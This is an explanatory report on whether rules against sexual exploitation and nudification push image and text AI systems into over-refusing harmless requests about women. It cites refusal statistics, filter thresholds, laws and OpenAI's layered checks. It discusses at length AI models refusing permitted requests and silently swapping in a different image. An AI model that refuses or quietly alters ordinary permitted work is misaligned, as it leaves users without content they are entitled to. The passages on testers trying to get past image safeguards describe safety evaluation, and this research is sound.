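# Rules against the sexual exploitation and objectification of women, and their side effects on generative AI

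## What the claim is and how AI models refuse requests

Generative AI models produce text or images in response to a written request, called a prompt. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic stop their models from answering some prompts, and sexual content is one of the things they restrict. They have good reason to do so, because people have used AI to make fake nude pictures of real women, and companies are under pressure from laws and official guidelines to keep their products from sexually exploiting or objectifying women.

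Some researchers think these rules make companies too cautious, so that their models refuse harmless requests for content about women. A model might, for instance, draw a man in swimming trunks but refuse to draw a woman in a swimsuit. Balestri (2024) states the claim most directly in *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o*, writing that regulation often results in "an overly cautious approach that inadvertently supports gender biases".

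1. Law shapes company policy. Because of legal duties, companies write stricter content rules than they otherwise would.
2. Policy shapes refusal mechanisms. Engineers turn the written rules into trained behaviour and automatic filters.
3. The mechanisms treat the genders unequally. They stop harmless requests about women more often than the same requests about men.
4. Unequal treatment reinforces bias. The difference strengthens a prejudice about women or does them some other harm, and is more than a nuisance.

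These can be true or false independently. A filter may block women more often than men because of its training images, even in a country with no law on the subject. Fear of bad press could also make a company as cautious as fear of a fine would. In either case, a test would find a gap between the genders that the law did not cause.

### Exploitation, objectification and intimate images

Sexual exploitation means taking advantage of someone's vulnerability, dependence or trust for sexual purposes, often for money. Trafficking is the standard example. Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images of a real person, authentic or AI-made, created or shared without that person's consent. Nudification, one way to make such images, uses AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude or sexualised one. Sexual exploitation and non-consensual intimate imagery both involve an identifiable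 victim. In a UN Women survey of women human rights defenders, activists and journalists, 12% said someone had shared personal images of them without consent, and 6% reported deepfakes or manipulated images, according to UN Geneva's *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*.

Objectification is a much wider idea. The rough definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification* is seeing or treating a person, usually a woman, as an object. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum broke this down further. Nussbaum (1995), in *Objectification*, lists seven ways to treat a person as a thing:

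- as a tool for one's own purposes
- as lacking self-determination
- as lacking agency
- as interchangeable with others
- as something one may break into or smash
- as something that can have an owner
- as something whose feelings need not count

Nussbaum calls objectification "a relatively loose cluster-term". People sometimes use the word when only one of the features is present, but more often there are several. The philosopher Rae Langton later added three more features: reducing a person to their body, reducing them to their appearance, and treating them as unable to speak.

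Philosophers also disagree about whether objectification is always wrong. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and the writer Andrea Dworkin held that it damages a woman's humanity, and that under gender inequality her consent does not make it permissible. Nussbaum thinks some forms are always a moral problem, while others can be harmless, or even a good part of sexual life, between people who respect each other as equals. The answer depends on context, which is difficult for a company that has to apply one rule to millions of prompts.

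Neither Nussbaum's list nor Langton's includes nudity. One of Nussbaum's examples is a page from the April 1995 issue of *Playboy*, which shows photos of an actress playing at a celebrity tennis event with her skirt hiked up, captioned "Why We Love Tennis". The woman is clothed, the event is public and the photos are real. Much of the objectification comes from the caption, which reduces a skilled player to a body for men to look at. A filter that scored only the pictures could easily miss the objectification.

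Three cases show how much these things differ. A nudified photo of a real woman has a victim who never agreed to it, but it may look like any other nude. A sexist advert may have no such victim. *AI has a problem with objectifying women* (2024), an essay by an AI researcher, describes commercials in which women in bikinis eat burgers to sell pickup trucks, and an AI-generated demonstration image of a half-naked woman in a bikini made of fried chicken. An illustration of breastfeeding for a health leaflet may show a bare breast and have none of the features on either list, yet a ranking by bare skin could rate it worse than the advert. A nudity filter is far easier to build than a filter for objectification, but a company that uses one to comply with a rule about objectification will let some sexist material through and block some harmless material.

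### Where a refusal comes from

A refusal happens when a model, or the filters around it, declines to produce what the user asked for. The cause can arise at several stages of building and running the system, and the user usually cannot tell which.

The earliest point at which a company can intervene is the training data, where it can delete material before the model learns from it. The model then becomes bad at producing what was rare in its data, so the user may not get the picture even though this is not strictly a refusal. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes this process for a 2022 image generator. The company used classifiers, which are models that score text or an image for a category such as sexual content and block or remove whatever scores above a threshold. OpenAI chose a threshold that would catch all the bad images even if it also removed many good ones, reasoning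 that it could add data later but could hardly remove what a model had already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule.

The filters also removed more images of women than of men. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the image captions, and "man" only 6%. When OpenAI asked a test model trained on the filtered data for "a ceo", it drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the original data might have shown women in more sexualised settings and that the classifiers might have been biased. The 14% drop therefore reflects the removal of both sexual images, which the filter was meant to catch, and harmless ones. Giving extra weight to under-represented images in training brought both changes in word frequency to within one percentage point of zero. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI loosened its filters for the next model,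 which reduced the bias against images of women.

Feedback during training is another source of refusals. After learning from raw data, a model goes through post-training, in which people or other AI models judge its answers and training favours the kinds that score well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models mentions outside workers who choose between answers and test the models' safety. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses feedback from AI. On harmless prompts, one model scores how helpful the answer is, a second checks whether it is a refusal, and the average becomes the reward. A habit of refusing learned this way is part of the model itself and doesn't require a list of forbidden words. If raters scored a risky answer about a woman's body lower than a needless refusal, the model would learn to refuse.

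The remaining checks run while the product is in use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes them. First, a language model compares the request with company policy and can refuse it before the image generator receives it. A separate monitoring model then checks all text and pictures going into the generator, and finally checks the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI tested these checks with prompts written to produce forbidden images. For its main model, they blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts and 16.3% of the violent or gory ones. The second figure is lower because most of the violent prompts led to an acceptable picture.

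Error messages occasionally show which stage of a system blocked a request. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer copied one that listed the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual", so the request had passed the earlier checks and the finished picture had failed. The developer complained that similar requests went through in ChatGPT. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in *OVERT*, a test built from harmless prompts that look harmful. DALL·E 3 refused 18.5% of the prompts through its programming interface and 51.7% on the ChatGPT website, and they suspect the website's filter settings are stricter. An experiment on a named model therefore tests one product built around it, with the settings the company had chosen at the time.

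Researchers must also decide what counts as a refusal. Cheng and colleagues counted one when no image came back or the image was fully masked. *Competing Rewards* has a five-step scale for text: a direct answer, partial help, a plain "can't", a refusal that cites policy, and a shutdown that scolds the user or rejects even safe related requests. A study that counts only apologies as refusals will miss partial help.

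### Over-refusal and false positives

Over-refusal is the refusal of a request that is harmless and allowed by the company's own policy. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the textbook example, "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program but contains the word "kill" and the name of an animal. The corresponding error in a classifier is a false positive, which means flagging harmless content. False positives cause over-refusals, but a model can also over-refuse because of its training, with no classifier involved. Anthropic reports the two separately. It says that Mythos 5.1 itself rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, while the cybersecurity classifiers around Fable 5.1 still block some harmless uses.

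Lowering the threshold out of caution can create a gender gap even if no rule mentions women. Suppose a classifier gives a harmless picture of a man in swimwear a sexual-content score of 0.3 and a matching picture of a woman 0.6 (the numbers are invented). With a threshold of 0.7, both pass. If the company lowers the threshold to 0.5, the filter blocks only the picture of the woman. At 0.2 it blocks both, and the gap disappears. Legal pressure could move the threshold, but the difference in scores must have another source, most likely the data or the people who labelled it.

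Safety and over-refusal tend to rise together. Across the image generators and kinds of content they tested, Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.898 between safe handling of harmful prompts and refusal of harmless ones, where 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly. For harmless prompts in the sexual-content category, refusal rates ran from 7.5% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 to 68% for Google's Imagen 3. These rates describe hard cases, not everyday use, because the researchers selected prompts that another model tended to refuse.

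OpenAI measured the trade-off between safety and over-refusal in a single product. For the *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), it ran its image generator on conversations in which testers had tried to get round the safeguards. Adding the chat model's own refusals to the filters raised the safety score from 0.955 to 0.971 but lowered the score for avoiding over-refusal from 0.941 to 0.856. Wrongful refusals therefore rose from about 6% to about 14%, a large increase for a gain of 1.6 points in safety, though ordinary users write fewer such borderline prompts. The Images 2.5 card has no matching figure for harmless requests.

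Text models can do far better on their makers' own tests. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a review of one of Anthropic's reports, states that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, up from 0.05% for the earlier Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also treats over-caution as a drawback in its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and writes there that unhelpfulness is "never trivially" safe.

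Single complaints are weak evidence of a gender gap. In *TO OPENAI*, another forum post, a paying user reports that a request for a picture of a woman running barefoot across a sunlit field was blocked. The same user lists "Fluffy Bunny" and "Happy Cloud Smiling" among the blocked prompts, which suggests a general fault at least as much as a problem specific to images of women.

### Three meanings of "gender bias"

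The claim is mainly about the gender gap in refusals, which is the difference in refusal rate between requests that are identical except for the gender they mention. Researchers can measure it by changing "man" to "woman" in a request. What the gap means depends on whether the request is harmless. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) covers harmful prompts about different groups. In its tests, every model except GPT-4o complied least often when the prompt concerned transgender women or men. A higher refusal rate on harmful prompts gives a group more protection, so this gap is uneven safety rather than over-refusal.

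A model may also respond differently depending on the user's gender. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) tested GPT-3.5, an older model, with invented users who stated their gender, and found that it refused requests for censored information significantly more often when the user was a woman than when the user was a man. The requests need not concern women, so rules about depicting women are an unlikely explanation. Refusal rates also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which tested prompts with different personas, Llama 2 13B wrongly refused 74.29% of the time on a task about offensive language when the prompt did not force it to answer. Models generally refused less when the prompt forced an answer.

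The third meaning concerns what models produce when they do not refuse. They may show women in stereotyped or demeaning ways, or leave them out, as when the filtered model showed chief executives almost exclusively as men. UN Geneva, citing UN Women, reports that when researchers asked language models to complete sentences that began with a person's gender, about one in five completions were sexist or misogynistic. Remedies for this problem and for over-refusal can conflict, because a stricter filter may remove demeaning pictures of women but also block more harmless ones. UN Women wants governments to do more about gender in AI. Of 138 countries assessed, only 24 refer to gender in their national AI strategies.

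## What the laws and guidelines require

The laws that allow fines against AI companies over sexual images are recent, and most cover only realistic pictures of real people. Treaties and guidelines against stereotypes are older and much broader, but they either bind only governments or aren't binding. None of these texts requires a company to refuse a picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit. They could still give it a reason to refuse, because almost all the penalties are for blocking too little.

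### The EU ban on non-consensual intimate imagery

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery. Lawmakers added the ban after a scandal over sexualised pictures from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The ban, set out in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), covers systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent".

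The regulation's recitals, which are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law, explain how narrow these terms are:

- Material is realistic if it shows the person's face, voice or body in a credible way, even in an absurd setting. Cartoons and physically impossible bodies fall outside the ban.
- The person must be identifiable, so nudes of invented people fall outside it too.
- Intimate parts are the genitals, pubic area and anus, and "exposed buttocks or exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae". A partly nude picture that reveals none of these is outside the ban.
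- Editing an existing intimate picture counts only if the edit exposes more or changes the sexual activity. A user may change the background.

The ban covers only pictures of real people that show an intimate part, so it does not cover a picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit, or even a realistic picture of a real woman in one. The definition of intimate parts differs by sex. A realistic AI picture of a real man without a shirt shows no intimate part, while the same picture of a woman does. A filter that followed the law exactly would therefore refuse some requests about real women that it accepted about real men. This would not be over-refusal, because the picture of the woman is unlawful without her consent.

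The ban applies to providers, who put AI systems on the market, and to deployers, who use them professionally. Deployers violate it only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. Private users are not deployers under the AI Act, so criminal law has to deal with them. A provider violates the ban if the system's purpose is to make such pictures, as with a nudification app. A provider also violates it if the pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of a system that has other purposes and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This second rule covers chatbots and general image generators. Their makers need safeguards that reliably prevent the material, and they must correct misuse they observe or others report.

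One recital lists examples of safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, prompt filters, content classifiers, usage restrictions and ways to report abuse. AI companies already use most of these, and the mention of refusal training directly links the law to models' refusals. Providers may choose other measures. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. This standard could tighten without any change in the law, because once large companies adopt stricter filters, those filters become the state of the art. The definition of adequacy doesn't include how many harmless requests a safeguard blocks. A company could argue that a filter with too many false positives is not "reasonable", but this isn't explicit in the recital.

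Some commenters on the drafts worried about side effects. Ireland supported the ban but wanted careful drafting "to avoid any unintended consequences", according to comments collected by the Council of the European Union (2026). In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch warned that a ban could go further than intended, particularly for open-source AI. It wanted no liability for providers who take proper precautions when other people misuse their systems. The European Parliament's version had an exemption for "effective safety measures", as the law firm Slaughter and May reported, and the final text keeps much of that protection. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi criticised the new bans as rushed and "inserted through the wrong process".

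Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. The Commission's guidelines for applying it are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, so for now companies have to guess what counts as adequate compliance. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible when the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

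### The United States and the United Kingdom

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 covers publishing intimate pictures, not generating them. Knowingly publishing an intimate picture of an identifiable adult without consent can bring up to two years in prison, whether the picture is authentic or a "digital forgery". A picture counts as a forgery only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic one. Here too, the definition of an intimate picture mentions the female nipple but not the male one.

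Since May 2026, the act has also required platforms that host users' posts to remove a non-consensual intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can seek civil penalties from platforms that don't comply. A chatbot that gives a picture to one user isn't hosting public posts, so the act puts much less pressure on its maker than on a social network. A company that runs both, as xAI does, is under more pressure than one that runs only a chatbot.

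The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible for them, with damages of up to $150,000, or $250,000 in cases linked to offences such as stalking or sexual assault. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in January 2026, but the House of Representatives must also pass it. The bill mainly targets people who make or share the pictures, so it would not set a safeguard standard for AI companies as the EU ban does.

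Since February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to create a realistic intimate picture of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence can bring a fine or a short prison sentence, and mostly applies to the person who types the prompt. The government also announced an offence for companies that supply tools designed for nudification. General image generators are not designed for this, although users may try to use them for it. The Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on internet platforms, poses a greater threat to large companies because fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue. Its duties mainly apply to services where users can see one another's content, so some chatbots may fall outside them.

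Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Targeted and Ignored* that the UK now also has a 48-hour deadline for removing these pictures, while the EU has no fixed one. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. Some matches were only search records for content that may never have existed, but the researchers found sexualised fakes of eight members online, all of them women. The audit shows why laws with neutral wording may have unequal effects. If most victims are women, even an accurate filter will stop far more requests about women than about men. That difference alone does not show how the filter treats harmless requests.

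### Minnesota and China

Minnesota's law puts more direct pressure on AI companies than the Take It Down Act. It was the first outright ban on nudification technology in any US state, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*, though Texas and California also have laws aimed at operators of such tools. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person, or doing it for them. Nudifying means showing an intimate part that the original picture did not, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it belongs to that individual. Tools that require real technical skill from the user, such as manual photo-editing software, are exempt.

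The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Victims can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. The intimate parts include the "inner thigh" and the "breast", as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office notes in *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026). The list does not distinguish between women and men. A realistic edit that replaces someone's trousers with a swimsuit might therefore break this law, although the EU ban would allow it.

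The Minnesota text also has no exception for consent and no defence for a company with good safeguards. A guest on a programme by MPR News (2026), the state's public radio service, explained that a provider could be liable even if it tried to prevent such pictures, and even if the person in them had agreed. In its lawsuit against the state, xAI argues that the law covers "humorous, scientific, artistic, satirical or innocuous images" (MPR News, 2026). Its complaint includes satirical pictures of two men, Donald Trump and Elon Musk, and a company worried about this law would have reason to restrict pictures of men as well as women.

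Minnesota's legislators passed the state's ban on AI nudification by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The law took effect on 1 August 2026. In September, a district judge refused to suspend it because xAI had not shown irreparable harm and had waited too long to ask. On 2 October, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI's lawsuit continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The court gave no reasons in its one-sentence order, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is unclear whether the judges think the law goes too far.

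China's rules cover more than pictures of real people. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer these services to the public in China. Providers must not generate obscene or pornographic content, and if they find illegal content they must stop it, remove it and improve the model. Penalties come mostly from other laws, and regulators can order a company to suspend its service. The measures also require providers to prevent discrimination, including sex discrimination, when they choose training data, build models and run services. An AI company in China therefore has a reason to block sexual content and, at least on paper, a duty not to treat women unfairly when it does.

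### Treaties and guidelines on stereotypes

The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW) is the UN's main treaty on women's rights. Balestri cites it as background to the rules on AI content. Article 6 requires states to suppress trafficking in women and the exploitation of prostitution. Article 5, which is much broader, requires them to change social and cultural patterns in order to eliminate prejudices and practices based on "stereotyped roles for men and women". In 2017, the committee that monitors the treaty recommended that governments encourage the media, including social media companies, to regulate themselves against gender stereotypes.

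CEDAW binds the states that have ratified it, so no regulator can fine a company such as OpenAI under it for a sexist picture. The United States, where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are based, signed it in 1980 but never ratified it. A government could, however, carry out its treaty duties by passing a national law that binds companies.

CEDAW can also support the opposite complaint, that a measure meant to protect women discriminates against them. Its definition of discrimination covers distinctions and restrictions based on sex that have the "effect or purpose" of impairing women's rights, so a measure can be discriminatory even if it was well intended. If a protective filter kept women from getting health information, a state could treat this as a problem under the treaty. A refusal to draw one swimsuit picture would be a much weaker case.

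UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, adopted in 2021, says that governments should make sure that "gender stereotyping and discriminatory biases are not translated into AI systems". It addresses the subject much more directly than CEDAW, which dates from 1979, but it carries no fines. It also doesn't say whether a company should deal with a stereotype by blocking pictures of women or by improving the pictures.

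Some rules on stereotypes do bind businesses. Since 2019, an industry rule has barred British advertisers from using gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm or serious offence. A company that used an AI-generated picture in a sexist advert could break this rule, but the maker of the image generator would not, because it didn't publish the advert.

The difference between these texts and the laws on intimate imagery weakens the first link of the claim. The rules with heavy fines mostly cover realistic nudes of real people, which a company can refuse without refusing harmless pictures of invented women. The texts that could justify caution about women's bodies in general, such as CEDAW and UNESCO's recommendation, carry no fines for a chatbot maker. A company may still write a stricter policy after reading them, but it would be doing so voluntarily or in response to public opinion,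 not to comply with a legal duty.

### Why a company might block too much

Even a narrow law can make companies cautious about content it doesn't ban. Legal scholars such as Jack Balkin use the term "collateral censorship" for cases where an intermediary removes lawful content to avoid liability for unlawful content. Intermediaries have a reason to remove too much, because they can be fined for letting unlawful content through, while the loss from a wrongful removal falls mostly on the user.

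In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for having obscene books in their shops, even if they didn't know what was in them. The court reasoned that a bookseller would sell only books he had inspected, which would keep lawful books from the public too. Minnesota's law raises a similar concern, since a company's knowledge and precautions make no difference to its liability.

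The penalties in the main laws are very uneven:

| Law | Who could pay | Penalty for blocking too little | Rule on blocking too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act ban | AI providers and professional users | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | No penalty in the ban |
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms hosting users' posts | Civil penalties | Immunity for removals in good faith |
| England and Wales, creation offence | Mostly individual users | Fine or prison | None |
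| Minnesota nudification law (on hold) | Owners of websites and software | Up to $500,000 per use, plus damages | None |
| China's Interim Measures | Providers of public AI services | Penalties under other laws, suspension of service | General duty to prevent sex discrimination |

The Take It Down Act is the clearest example of a law that favors removing pictures over leaving them up. A platform that removes a picture in good faith is not liable for the removal, even if the picture turns out to be lawful, and the act has no appeal procedure for the person who posted it. Platforms have 48 hours to decide, so they have a strong incentive to delete the picture when a request is doubtful.

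The same incentive can produce a gender gap even if the company has no prejudice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 1,000 requests to edit a photo of a woman would lead to an unlawful picture, but only one in 100,000 requests to edit a photo of a man. Suppose also that refusing a harmless request costs the company one unit and letting an unlawful picture through costs it 5,000. For every 1,000 requests about women, the company would expect to lose 5,000 units by accepting them all and 999 by refusing them all. For every 1,000 requests about men, it would expect to lose 50 by accepting and almost 1,000 by refusing. If it had no better way to tell requests apart, it would save money by refusing every request about women and none about men, even though 999 of every 1,000 requests about women would be harmless.

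Real companies can do better than this because they can look at what each user asks for. The example also fits Minnesota's fines per use much better than the EU ban, which doesn't charge a provider a fixed sum for every bad picture. Compliance with the EU ban depends on whether the provider's safeguards as a whole are reasonable and adequate, so one failure need not be a violation. Over-refusal also hurts an AI company more than a wrongful removal hurts a social network, because a social network loses little when one post disappears, while a paying user who can't get a picture from one chatbot may switch to another.

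The timing is a more serious problem for the claim. OpenAI described its DALL·E 2 filters in 2022, and Balestri tested ChatGPT-4o in 2024. The Take It Down Act dates from 2025, and the English creation offence, the Minnesota law and the EU ban did not apply until 2026. None of these laws can have caused the earlier refusals unless companies were preparing for them before they existed. But companies already faced older laws, above all those against child sexual abuse material, and had reason to fear a public scandal. Researchers could test the effect of the EU ban by sending the same harmless prompts to the same product before and after December 2026, from inside and outside the EU. If refusals of prompts about women rose only inside the EU, that would be much better evidence than the wording of the law.

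### What happened after FOSTA

The best-studied case of this kind is FOSTA, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, which the US Congress passed in March 2018. FOSTA removed part of the protection that another law, Section 230, had given websites from most liability for what their users posted. It also criminalized running an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate someone else's prostitution. The penalty is up to 10 years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases, such as when the offender recklessly disregards the fact that they are contributing to sex trafficking.

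Companies responded almost at once. The classified advertising site Craigslist closed its entire US personals section within days of the final vote in Congress, before the president had signed the law, saying it could not take the risk "without jeopardizing all our other services". The section included ordinary adverts from people looking for dates or friends. Craigslist could have tried to remove only adverts for prostitution, but it would have had to check an enormous number of posts, and any mistake could have been very costly. In the same week, Reddit, a network of discussion forums, closed several forums about escorts and "sugar" relationships.

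In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that prosecutors had brought only one case under the new offence in almost three years. Prosecutors told the auditors that the law was new and that older charges such as money laundering already worked well. The auditors also found that platforms in the commercial sex market had moved abroad or split up, which made it harder for the police to gather evidence. In 2023, five years after the Craigslist section closed, a federal appeals court read the law narrowly, as covering people who aid and abet prostitution but not those who merely discuss it or give safety advice.

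*Erased* (2020), by Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf, examines FOSTA's effects on sex workers. Of the 98 people who answered its online survey, about 72% reported more economic instability and about a third reported more violence from clients. These figures are less reliable than the audit's count of prosecutions, because the respondents were volunteers and the researchers worked with a sex workers' advocacy group that opposed the law. The FBI had also seized Backpage, the largest site for sex work adverts, a few days before FOSTA became law. Many respondents probably lost income because of the seizure, which did not depend on FOSTA.

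FOSTA is good evidence that a rarely prosecuted law can make companies remove lawful content, but it is weaker evidence about AI. FOSTA threatened the people who ran websites with prison, while the EU ban threatens companies with fines and accepts reasonable safeguards as a defence. Craigslist could also give up one free section and keep its main business, but an image generator would lose much of its value if it stopped drawing women. An AI company is more likely to lower the threshold at which a classifier blocks content, which is cheaper than closing a section and harder for outsiders to notice.

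FOSTA also provides little evidence about a gender gap. Craigslist removed both men's and women's adverts, and neither the federal audit nor the survey compared harmless posts by or about the two sexes. The FOSTA parallel therefore supports the claim's first link, from law to overcautious policy, much more than its third, from the mechanisms to unequal treatment.

### Duties that push the other way

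Laws against sex discrimination do little to stop a chatbot from refusing to draw a woman in a swimsuit. A 2004 EU directive bans sex discrimination in access to goods and services, and Britain's Equality Act has similar rules for service providers, but these laws mainly protect the customer. If the chatbot refuses male and female users alike, neither has received worse service because of their sex. The EU directive also excludes media content and advertising.

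A better case would allege indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. Suppose a chatbot often blocked harmless questions about breast cancer or pregnancy. Women would probably ask more of these questions than men, so the filter would disadvantage them more. The company would then have to show that the filter was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Preventing abuse is clearly a legitimate aim, but the company might struggle to defend the filter if a better one was available. Indirect discrimination would be much harder to argue for filters on pictures, because it is less clear that these disadvantage female users more than male users.

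The AI Act addresses bias, but it requires little from most chatbot makers. From December 2027 at the earliest, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose job applicants, will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. For other AI systems, the 2026 regulation lets companies use sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. A company could use such data to check whether its filters treat women unfairly, but the regulation "does not create any obligation" to do so.

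Platforms have stronger duties of proportionality. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to be diligent, objective and proportionate when they restrict what users post, and to consider freedom of expression. Hosting services must also give users reasons for a removal. The UK's Online Safety Act requires services to have particular regard to free expression. Both laws deal mainly with content that users share, so it isn't clear how far they protect someone whose prompt a private chatbot refuses. In a statement accompanying the ban on intimate imagery, EU lawmakers say that the ban is closely tailored and a justified limit on free expression, but this does not give users a right to complain if a company goes further than the law requires.

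Defenders of the ban have a good reply to the complaint that its standards are vague. People who make abusive pictures keep finding new ways around filters, so a detailed list of required filters would soon be out of date, and it might even show abusers what they had to get past. The ban is meant to act before the damage happens. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead the work on it, said "we are stopping it at source". *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) quotes this remark and reports that 99% of deepfake pornography targets women. Because the harm is on that scale and a picture is unlikely to be removed once it has spread, lawmakers had good reason to accept that AI systems would wrongly refuse some requests.

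But the reply only defends flexibility about methods. The EU text is flexible about which safeguards a company uses but fairly precise about which pictures are unlawful, so a company can block those pictures and still allow swimsuits, cartoons and invented people. Minnesota's law is much harder to defend in this way, because changing techniques don't justify leaving out consent or punishing a company that has taken every reasonable precaution. A regulator can also measure false positives even as techniques change. The Commission could use its final guidelines to explain that an adequate safeguard should also let harmless requests through, and to ask companies to test this separately for women and men. Companies could still change their filters as new kinds of abuse appeared, but they would have a legal reason to care about blocking harmless requests as well as missing unlawful ones.

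## How AI companies turn the rules into refusals

AI companies forbid more sexual content than the laws on intimate imagery do. OpenAI, for example, tries to stop its image generator from producing any erotic picture, even of a fictional adult. But some of these restrictions are older than the laws, and OpenAI relaxed several of its image rules in 2025 while lawmakers were tightening theirs. The companies' documents are therefore better evidence that company policies lead to refusals than that the laws led to those policies.

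### One request through OpenAI's checks

A woman might upload a holiday photo of herself in a swimsuit and ask ChatGPT to replace the hotel behind her with a beach. The EU ban allows this edit because it exposes nothing new. OpenAI's first check now uses a language model to compare the request with company policy. In April 2026, text classifiers did this job, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). A language model can apply a written rule to a whole sentence, so in principle it should be less likely to react to the word "swimsuit" alone, but OpenAI has not published a comparison of the two.

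If the request passes, the monitoring model checks the photo and the text, and OpenAI also analyses the two together to find malicious edits. A swimsuit photo is harmless on its own, and an instruction to make something see-through is harmless if the photo shows a curtain, but that instruction applied to the swimsuit photo is probably an attempt at nudification.

The monitor can't detect from a photo whether the person in it agreed to the edit. A user who claims to be the woman in the photo may be a man who copied it from her social media account. OpenAI's video app Sora, which closed in April 2026, addressed this by letting users depict other people only if those people had opted in. Without such a feature, a cautious company may block edits that the person in the photo would have welcomed.

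The user may also look younger than she is. For its March 2025 image generator, OpenAI built a classifier that sorted uploaded pictures into realistic adults, realistic children and pictures with no realistic person. It set the classifier to label doubtful cases as children. In a test, the classifier correctly labelled 97% of realistic pictures of children but only about 78% of realistic pictures of adults. Some of the mislabelled adults may have been put in the group with no realistic person rather than labelled as children. At launch OpenAI did not allow edits to realistic photos of children, so a woman whom the classifier mistook for a child could not edit her own holiday photo. OpenAI did not report separate results for women and men.

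Finally, the monitor checks the finished picture. To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images. Of the 3,112 pictures it generated, 685 broke its policy. The image check caught 87.3% of these and the prompt check caught 77.2%. Together they caught 96.1%, missing 27 pictures.

Using several checks makes sense for safety, but each one can also block harmless requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three independent checks each wrongly block 4% of harmless requests about women and 1% of those about men. Together they would block 11.5% of the requests about women and 3% of those about men, so the 3-point gap at each check would grow to more than 8 points. The real effect is probably smaller, because checks tend to make mistakes on the same requests.

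The "thinking" mode in Images 2.0 can turn a forbidden request into an acceptable one instead of refusing it. In the test, 6.7% of the pictures produced in this mode broke the policy, compared with 22% in the standard mode. A user who asked for a woman in lingerie might get a woman in a dress, with no error message. Researchers who counted only refusals would count this as a fulfilled request, so they also need to check whether the picture matches what the user asked for.

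### Harmless requests in OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI has published several figures on harmless requests that its image and video products refused. The ones for sexual content range from 2.4% to 14.1%:

| Product and test | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o images (March 2025), erotic content, testers' conversations | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o images, erotic content, computer-generated conversations | 14.1% |
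| GPT-4o images, realistic everyday prompts on all topics | 0.7% |
| Sora 2 video (September 2025), sexual content, no real person's likeness | 3.8% |
| Sora 2 video, sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 2.4% |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 (2026) | Not published |

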